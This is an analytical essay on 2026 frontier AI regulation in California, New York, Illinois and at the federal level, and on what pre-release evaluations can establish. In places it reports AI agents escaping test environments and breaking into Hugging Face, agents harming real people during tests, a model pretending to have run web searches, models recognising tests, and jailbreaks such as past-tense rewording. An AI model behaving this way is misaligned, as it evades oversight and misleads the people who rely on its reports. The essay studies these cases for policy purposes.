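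Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as going significantly further than the other two states. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*, while trade groups worried about liability and the effect on open-source work.

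| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has kept its own safety commitments, so a developer with an undemanding plan can pass easily. This makes the audit weaker than a financial audit, which checks a company's accounts against standards that the company didn't write. The developer also picks the auditor and presumably pays for the audit. The audit can still catch broken commitments that outsiders reading a redacted framework would struggle to spot.

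Illinois modelled its act on the other two laws. By the time its governor signed it in July 2026, New York had dropped its ban on unsafe releases.

### What the first year showed

In 2026 AI companies disclosed dozens of "loss-of-control" incidents, in which AI agents escaped their testing environments or attacked outside systems. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI agents coordinated, got around security controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The incident involved both hacking and loss of control, two of the three dangers listed in SB 53's opening findings.

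Yet Pho reported that the state considered the incident below the law's reporting threshold. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, calls it unclear whether any incident of the past year met the threshold. Under the law's definition, a hack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage can count only if the model deceived its developer and materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Lawyers could argue at length about both conditions, which explains the uncertainty. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them.

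It is also hard to tell what companies have reported to the state, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature summaries of the reports, but it can't include anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, according to the text of the law on CounselStack.

There is little sign that SB 53 has been enforced. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reviews the law's record and describes criticism and new bills but no fine. Andrew Doris, of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, told the Outpost that the law may have made Californians "somewhat safer, but certainly not safe".

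There is even less evidence on the quality of the published documents. Moses complains that developers' risk reports consistently underestimate threats and omit important facts, including cases of models going rogue. This is one newcomer's impression rather than a systematic comparison, though it is consistent with the incidents. Singer and colleagues list how detailed a framework should be among the choices California still has to make, which suggests the law hasn't yet produced a common standard.

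Two think tanks with different outlooks both approve of the basic design. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, which generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, but want California to become better able to evaluate models and to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Their approval deserves slightly less weight because one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the 2025 state report that first proposed "trust but verify" and has since joined Anthropic.

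On their account, the main purpose of SB 53 is to produce evidence for later policy. If so, its narrow definition of an incident may be a worse flaw than its lack of a ban, because most of the evidence would come from near misses, and the law lets companies keep nearly all of them private.

### Whether publicity binds a developer

Defenders of disclosure laws can reply that once a company has published its plan and test results, the public, investors and courts can punish it for behaving badly, so the laws don't depend mainly on the fine.

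Public pressure influenced California policy in 2026. In September, Newsom responded to the year's incidents with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites agents defeating security protocols and apparent attempts to use AI to create bioweapons. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. But the companies that faced this pressure and the push for stricter rules had been candid when the law may not have required it. A developer that kept quiet would have done better, so reputation can discipline companies only if they all have to disclose the same things.

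A $1 million fine is unlikely to worry investors. They care more about being misled, and shareholders can sue over false statements that affected the price of their shares. A published framework gives them more statements to check. But an accurate warning usually helps a company defend itself against such a suit, so the threat of one discourages companies from lying about a dangerous model but does little to discourage them from releasing it.

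SB 53 doesn't let members of the public sue a developer for violating its own safety framework. Someone harmed by a model could still bring an ordinary negligence case and show the jury that the company had ignored its plan, which would probably hurt the company's defense. A vague plan is again less legally risky for the developer. Another California law, SB 813, tries to reward developers for going further by creating state-approved bodies that can verify a model's safety. A developer that undergoes an audit can cite it if someone later sues, although the audit doesn't settle the case. Moses notes that these audits are voluntary.

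All three channels therefore punish dishonesty more reliably than recklessness. This helps somewhat, because a regulator can do very little with false information, but it is far from preventing an unsafe release.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In November 2026, Newsom's administration concluded that the standards companies wrote for themselves were no longer enough. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations developed with a panel of outside experts. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would examine models during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) explained that this power was meant for use against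 companies that refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. Newsom has defended his 2024 veto as "the right decision at the time".

Bauer-Kahan's Assembly Bill 1, the ASSURE Act, would turn much of this into law. She introduced it on 7 December, and it would rewrite SB 53 in several ways:

- **Coverage.** The computing threshold would fall to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present figure, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill. "Large" would mean spending more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, whatever the company's revenue.
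- **Incidents.** Developers would have to report within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk, and the definition would take in the kind of loss-of-control incident seen in 2026.
- **Risk.** The threshold for a catastrophic risk would drop from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one.
- **Evaluators.** The state would assign independent evaluators to work inside large developers.
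- **Emergency orders.** The Office of Emergency Services could suspend a model's training, use or release, as Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported.

AB 1 would also require developers to assess and address severe threats before releasing a model or using it internally. This goes further than SB 53, which requires a company only to describe how it deals with such threats and then to do what it described. AB 1 would not create a licence, since a developer could release a model without the state's approval, but the state would have someone on site and the power to stop it.

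Having the state assign the evaluator fixes a weakness of the Illinois audit, because an evaluator the developer didn't choose has less reason to please it. An evaluator who is at the company all year can also look at a model before release, when problems are easiest to fix. American bank regulators similarly station examiners inside the largest banks. Their experience suggests a risk that people who spend years inside a company can come to see things its way.

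Finding enough evaluators may be harder. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that lawmakers were still learning what the job involves. Few people understand frontier models well enough to do it, and the companies they would be watching can offer them jobs. Among those who worked on the Carnegie report, Cuéllar went to Anthropic, one adviser to OpenAI, and another author to the Office of Emergency Services.

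The single-injury threshold looks odd in a law about catastrophes. If the bill keeps SB 53's list of causes, which covers weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes committed by an unsupervised model and loss of control, it won't apply to every accident involving a chatbot. It would still require developers to put a possible assault on one person in the same legal category of risk as an epidemic, and the Office of Emergency Services would need a way to tell the two apart quickly.

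Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill, expecting legislators to fix its technical problems, and notes that several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also praised it. He rejects the complaint that it would protect the leading laboratories from competition, because its meaningful restrictions fall on them. The lower computing threshold makes this argument a little less certain for companies just behind the frontier.

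California's attorney general is sponsoring AB 1, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A California bill passed in 2027 would usually take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of the legislature votes to declare it urgent. By then Congress may have overridden state laws of this kind, as one draft federal bill would do for three years.

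## What testing before release can establish

A rule that depends on how dangerous a model is needs some way to measure the danger. California's AB 1, for example, would let officials suspend a release, but they would need evidence to justify it. Much of that evidence would come from evaluations, which are structured tests of a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies and governments already rely partly on such tests for major release decisions.

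Evaluations measure three different things:

- **Capability:** what the model can do when someone tries hard to get it to, such as breaking into a computer network.
- **Behaviour:** what the model tends to do in a given situation, such as deceiving its user or working around a restriction.
- **Safeguards:** whether the developer's protections hold when testers try to get past them.

A model may do badly on one safety test and well on another. For example, it might be able to give instructions for making a nerve agent but refuse almost every request for them.

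Capability and safeguard tests give firmer evidence of danger than of safety. A model that breaks into a test network has the ability to do so, but if it fails, a more skilled tester might have got further. One successful attack proves that a safeguard can be bypassed, while a week of failed attacks proves only that one team didn't find a way. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which just putting a harmful request in the past tense got it past a model's safety training.

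### How an evaluation works

Testers first need access to the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarizes AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations. The standard calls for testers to at least be able to ask the model any question, and ideally to see its internal workings. It also calls for them to have enough time and computing power, and control over the methods and the presentation of results. Those testing capabilities may also want a version of the model without its usual refusals, since a refusal hides whether the model knows the answer.

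Next, the tester has to draw out the model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation. A model with software tools, repeated attempts and a large computing budget can do much more than the same model answering once. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could finish it until given a budget of at least 30 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have wrongly concluded that the models couldn't do it.

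Other research has found similar results. The Decoder reported that in AISI's research, models solved about 8% of cybersecurity tasks only with more than 10 million tokens. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an independent evaluator, in which better elicitation made more difference on some tasks than moving to a newer model. Even with a generous budget, results could improve further. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its own results as a conservative lower bound because it used one simple setup.

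Making a test more realistic can make it less safe. AISI gave AI agents internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation, because a real attacker would have it, and a few of them took action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring runs in real time, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Testing on a sealed network is safer, but the tester learns less about what would happen outside it. The problem is worse for biological tests, because nobody can ethically ask a novice to make a pathogen and see whether it works.

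The next step is to compare the results with a threshold, usually one from the developer's own safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published such frameworks. OpenAI's "high" level, for instance, covers models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. But a test produces a score, such as 14 tasks solved out of 20, and somebody has to judge whether that score shows the model could do so.

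After testing, someone decides how to act on the results. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

### What a clean record proves

If a tester runs a model n times and it never fails, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is p, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

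If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. Over 10 million uses, that result is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 30,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one failure in 10 million uses would take about 30 million trials without a failure.

Small tests can easily miss rare failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports 8 failures in 100,000 runs of one model. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would miss the failure about 92% of the time, but 10 million uses would produce it about 800 times.

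Very large tests are possible when a computer can mark the answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used a million trials on school mathematics problems. Where no errors occurred, it put the upper bound on the error rate at about 5 in a million, slightly above 3/n because it used a stricter confidence level. A 20-hour network attack takes too long to test a million times.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of actual use. A thousand trials made by rewording 20 questions may provide little more information than 20 trials would. If the model responds the same way to every rewording of a question, the bound is about 14% rather than 0.3%.

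Attackers violate the assumption more seriously, because they don't choose prompts at random. They keep trying, and they share what works. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always gets past a model's safeguards and the rest never do. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has less than a 10% chance of including one that works. The average failure rate is only 0.01%, but an attacker who has found such a prompt can get past the safeguards every time.

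In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict this kind of risk from small tests. They estimated how likely each prompt was to draw out harmful information, fitted a curve to the ten riskiest, and extrapolated to much larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. This improves on counting failures, but a tenfold error could decide whether a regulator should worry. Unlike real attackers, the simulated ones also didn't learn from failed attempts.

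### What a flag or a pass is worth

A regulator that screens many models faces a different problem. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the test flags 90% of the dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the safe ones (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged models, about 32%, are dangerous. Banning every flagged model would block about two safe ones for each dangerous one, so a law would make much better use of the test by requiring a closer look at flagged models. A pass is more informative, since only 5 of the 860 cleared models, about 0.6%, are dangerous, compared with 5% of all models before the test.

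These figures depend heavily on how common dangerous models are. If half of the models were dangerous, 10% of those cleared would be dangerous too. So as models become more capable, a pass may become weaker evidence of safety, even if the test stays just as accurate.

No regulator could fill in this table for today's frontier models, because measuring sensitivity requires a collection of models already known to be dangerous. Some benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) do have known answers, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) recommends publishing the full table for them instead of a single score. In one benchmark it examined, models judge whether an AI agent's actions were safe. A rule that always answered "unsafe" outscored five of the models. That rule has perfect sensitivity but no specificity, so a licensing policy that worked the same way would ban every model.

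### Whether tests measure the right thing

A precise benchmark score is no use if the benchmark measures the wrong thing. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only for known types of risk, mostly with fixed prompts. A pass or failure rate was the main or only measure in 79% of them. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, so the rest can count an insult the same as a working bomb recipe.

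A high safety score does not necessarily mean a safer model. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites evidence that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability, so a more capable model might look safer while also being better at helping someone do harm.

The most direct check is to predict how a model will behave and compare the prediction with its behaviour after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. They took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual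 set of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For those types of misbehaviour, the new method was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, about the same as guessing.

The method also badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2. Across all 20 types of misbehaviour, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. They also point out that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

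Outsiders can't easily repeat this work because only the developer has the private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of older chats instead, their predictions of which of two models would behave better were correct about 64% of the time.

### Models that recognize tests

Models can often tell a test from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of runs from each kind of conventional evaluation as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations.

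A model may recognize a test without behaving differently in it, and the evidence on whether recognition changes behavior is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) put language models in charge of simulated robots and gave them hazardous tasks. One model acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of its other runs. Suspicion might not explain the difference, since an obvious hazard could prompt both suspicion and caution, and *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one run, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be the right answer, then carried out the hazardous instruction.

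Developers can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects it is being tested, and compare how often those signs appear in tests and in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this but warns that a model may recognize a test without saying so in writing. For a regulator, this mainly weakens reassuring results. A model that misbehaves during a test has still misbehaved, but good behaviour is poor evidence of how the model will act in real use if it may have known it was being tested.

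### How quickly results go out of date

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks. The developer may train the model further, or connect it to new tools that let it act on advice it could previously only give. Customers may start using it for work that nobody tested. A model can also become more capable without any change to its weights, because its users can afford to run it for longer.

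Tests also become outdated as models improve. The longest task in AISI's set of narrow cybersecurity tests takes a human expert 12 hours. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks, so the set could no longer measure the limits of their ability.

Brundage and colleagues would tie each test result to a particular model version, set of safeguards and form of release. If one of these changed materially, the result would lapse or at least be reviewed. That is sensible, but there is no agreed definition of a material change. Developers may put off fixing faults if every small update requires a new test, but if few updates do, a regulator may be relying on results that no longer apply to the model in use.

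A test just before release can also come too late. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says risks are now emerging earlier, while developers are still building their models. AB 1's requirement to assess severe threats before internal use would cover some of that period.

### Who chooses and pays the tester

Outside evaluators get most of their funding from philanthropy and payments from AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers usually take part voluntarily, negotiate the contract and decide who gets access to the next model. So an evaluator might lose future work over a harsh report, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result.

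Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement. It covered 473 plants, according to 3ie, an organization that supports impact evaluations. For 233 of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies rechecked some of the reports, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

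Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the choice of auditor alone mattered. Rechecking the smoke from a chimney is easier than rechecking a judgement that a model won't help a novice build a weapon, but a second team could still repeat a random sample of an evaluator's tests.

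AB 1's state-assigned evaluators would be closer to the Gujarat reform than the Illinois audits are. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, an industry levy or a pool run by a regulator could pay for audits, but they don't recommend one because there is so little evidence. They estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at the specialist organizations that evaluate frontier models for safety, so a state assigning evaluators at random would have few to choose from. There are also so few frontier developers that a specialist firm would struggle to avoid depending on one of them for much of its income.

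Even a government tester that takes no money from a developer may need the developer's permission to test its models. Adan and colleagues argue that independent evaluators must be able to choose what they test, publish what they find and keep working after a critical report. Evaluators must also be able to run the tests themselves, because a regulator that can't would have to trust someone else's results. In a 2025 exercise, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing, but Singapore and Britain led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models itself.

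A developer can also obstruct an evaluator by withholding information. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a developer can't pass this way. Legislators could easily write this into a statute.

### Which rules today's tests can support

Current tests are good enough to support a requirement that developers test their models and publish the results, provided that they also publish the tests' methods and limits. They can also support a rule that a worrying result triggers stronger safeguards or a release to selected customers first. False alarms are tolerable under such a rule because they delay the developer and cost it some money but don't keep a safe model off the market for good.

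Officials need stronger evidence to block a release, and a capability test can sometimes provide it. If a model completes a 20-hour network attack, officials don't need statistics to know that it can. They still have to judge whether the safeguards are adequate and whether attackers already have something as good.

If a licence required proof that a model is safe, today's tests could not provide it. Bengio and colleagues say that computer scientists cannot yet offer robust, quantifiable assurances that a model will avoid specific harmful behaviour. A regulator could still license models that had passed a defined set of tests, as long as nobody treated the licence as a guarantee of safety.

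Defenders of testing rightly reply that imperfect tests still catch glaring dangers. If a model fails 1% of the time, 1,000 independent trials will almost certainly reveal the failure. The imaginary screening test above caught 45 of the 50 dangerous models. Williams and colleagues found that their method would have revealed the calculator trick before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. A regulator that waited for perfect tests would miss dangers it could easily have found.

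The reply holds only if somebody tries hard enough to find the danger. A rule that applies only when tests find a danger gives developers a reason to test less, because less testing will find fewer problems. Lawmakers can reduce that incentive by setting minimum standards for testers' access, time and computing budget, and by treating an inconclusive test as a reason for more safeguards. Several developers voluntarily treated inconclusive tests this way in 2025.

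## Government review before release in the United States and Britain

The executive order on AI that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 deliberately avoided creating a licence requirement for releasing models. By the end of that month, Anthropic had switched off two models on the government's orders, and OpenAI was offering another model only to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. Britain's tests are also voluntary, but they have not led to government control over who can use a model.

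### What the June order offered developers

The White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft of the order in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) attributes the delay to weeks of infighting among officials over how restrictive and how mandatory the testing should be.

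On paper, the side that wanted a voluntary programme won. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to build two things. One was a classified benchmark of how good models are at hacking and related work. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic spying, would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The other was a framework through which a developer could do three things if it chose:

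- ask the government whether a model it was building would be covered;
- give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with officials to pick "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public launch could be later still.

The order doesn't say what happens if officials object to what they find. It gives them no power to refuse or approve a release, so a developer that completes the review has no approval to show anyone.

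The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing is also narrower than it sounds. It means only that nothing in that section of the order authorizes a licence. Under a later clause, agencies keep every power they already hold by law, including any that could stop a release. Under another, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company that thought officials had turned the voluntary review into a licence couldn't sue them for breaching the disclaimer.

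### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department used such a power ten days later. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to the company's Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

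On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter that barred any foreign national from using either model. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own staff. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it cut off everyone.

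The letter was an "is-informed" letter. Export controls normally work from published lists of products that need a licence. An is-informed letter lets the department privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for something specific. The department doesn't have to consult the public first, and in this case the requirement took effect at once.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but finds no precedent for using those grounds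 to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

Restricting access by nationality is a reasonable way to guard against Chinese or Russian spies, but an odd response to concerns that a model's safeguards are too weak. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a Canadian hospital lost access.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

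The department's authority depends on treating access to a model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on this. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". But the rule requires a release of technology or source code, and Fable's users only get answers to their requests and never see the weights or the code.

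The department's past statements also suggest that it lacks power over remote access. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of cloud software as something other than an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if it already had that power.

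The department's best argument is probably based on distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough access lets a competitor rebuild much of what the model can do, access begins to look like a transfer. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this argument, because it has often complained about distillation by Chinese laboratories. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers that the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. That seems to be the right reading of the current rules, but distillation is a fairly good reason for Congress to change them.

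The ban on Anthropic's foreign employees has a stronger legal basis, at least for those who handle the weights directly, because giving someone the weights probably is a release of technology.

Anthropic complied, but a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. Legion, which used Fable and has employees in Canada, argued among other things that the department had exceeded its statutory powers. A challenge claiming only that the decision was careless or badly reasoned is much harder to bring, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the general statute that lets courts review agency actions.

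Members of Congress also objected. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dated 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they wrote that the step looked like a significant new use of export controls and that it raised questions for the whole American industry.

### Two accounts of the danger

Anthropic traces the order to a report in which Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, the company complained that the letter gave no specific reasons and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It said that other public models could do what the researchers had got Fable to do, and that the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours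 attacking the safeguards before the launch. It also argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so a rule that any narrow failure justifies a recall would stop all developers from releasing models.

The company repeated its view that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The government gave its fullest public account a month later, in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, appeared before a House committee. A congresswoman asked him about reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler said that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call, as S&P Global (2026) reported. When she pressed him on whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he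 said that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), handled that work. He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order. Applications for export licences go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an is-informed letter doesn't have to.

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have run those tests only after the order, or the department may have had intelligence about who was trying to get at the models, which no test of the safeguards would show. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a suspected link to a China-based group but attributes it to anonymous sources. Without a published assessment, outsiders cannot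 tell which explanation is right.

Most of the security experts who spoke up sided with the company. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and Facebook's former security chief, had read an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, don't already pose. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. These experts know the subject far better than most officials do, but they had no access to whatever the government was keeping secret, and their profession had just lost a useful tool. Their opinion is therefore better evidence about the safeguards than about the government's intelligence.

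### The price of getting Fable back

The department gave way in two steps. On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos to a set of American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and let its foreign employees use the model again. Nobody could use Fable, the version with more safeguards, for another four days, even though some customers already had access to Mythos, which had fewer. That makes sense if officials' concern was knowing who the users were.

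On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. According to his letter, seen by Reuters and reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity. The agreement to work with the government covers future models as well as the two in dispute.

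In its own announcement, Anthropic said it would give the government early access to any model that advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It would also supply staff to work beside the government's testers, and computing power for their research. Much of this continued nearly two years of cooperation. But the department had now "reserved the right" to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so, and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

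It isn't clear how much the 18 days improved safety. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If weaker models could already do the same things, as the company's tests found, an attacker lost very little. Lutnick described the purpose more broadly, writing that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). A developer could not learn from that statement what its next model has to do.

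### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

The US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. On 24 June, while Fable was still offline, chief executive Sam Altman told staff about the request and said the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, traced the request to two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch before it happened.

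Axios' source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it. OpenAI judged that the model did not cross its risk threshold and was better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking, though it acknowledged some uncertainty. Quartz (2026) reported that CAISI carried out the evaluation and that OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then launched the model publicly on 9 July.

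When OpenAI announced the preview, it said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. Altman was more specific on X, writing that thorough safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

He was right to separate the test from the customer list. A test is meant to show whether a model is dangerous, while a customer list also determines which firms get a better tool than their competitors for a couple of weeks. OpenAI hadn't named any of the firms on the list. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, described the arrangement as "No law. No process. No oversight."

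The White House denied that releases needed its approval. When the limits ended, an official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". This was legally correct, and OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 to everybody on 26 June without breaking any rule. But two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had shown that it could act against a model already on the market.

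Later in July, Constantin (2026), citing CNBC, wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed the government's approval for the lists of partners who receive their cybersecurity models. The approvals would run through a new programme called Gold Eagle, which Quartz (2026) described as a central body with authority over who gets new models. The White House again called participation voluntary. CNBC relied on anonymous sources, so its story deserves some caution, but it fits what Altman had told his staff. Under the June order, developers and officials were to select partners together, but if CNBC was right, officials now made the final decision.

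Kessler spoke more frankly at his hearing, when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward if the review was voluntary. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the June order. Four days after S&P Global reported this exchange, Google said that it too had given the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before its release.

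### A framework that stayed secret

The 60 days ended at the start of August, and an official told CBS News that the framework was done (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House didn't publish it, but staff went through it with invited companies on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported that only the select group that might take part would get the details. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published some of those details the same day. The government would keep the models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them, and officials from several agencies would share the review so that no single office controlled it.

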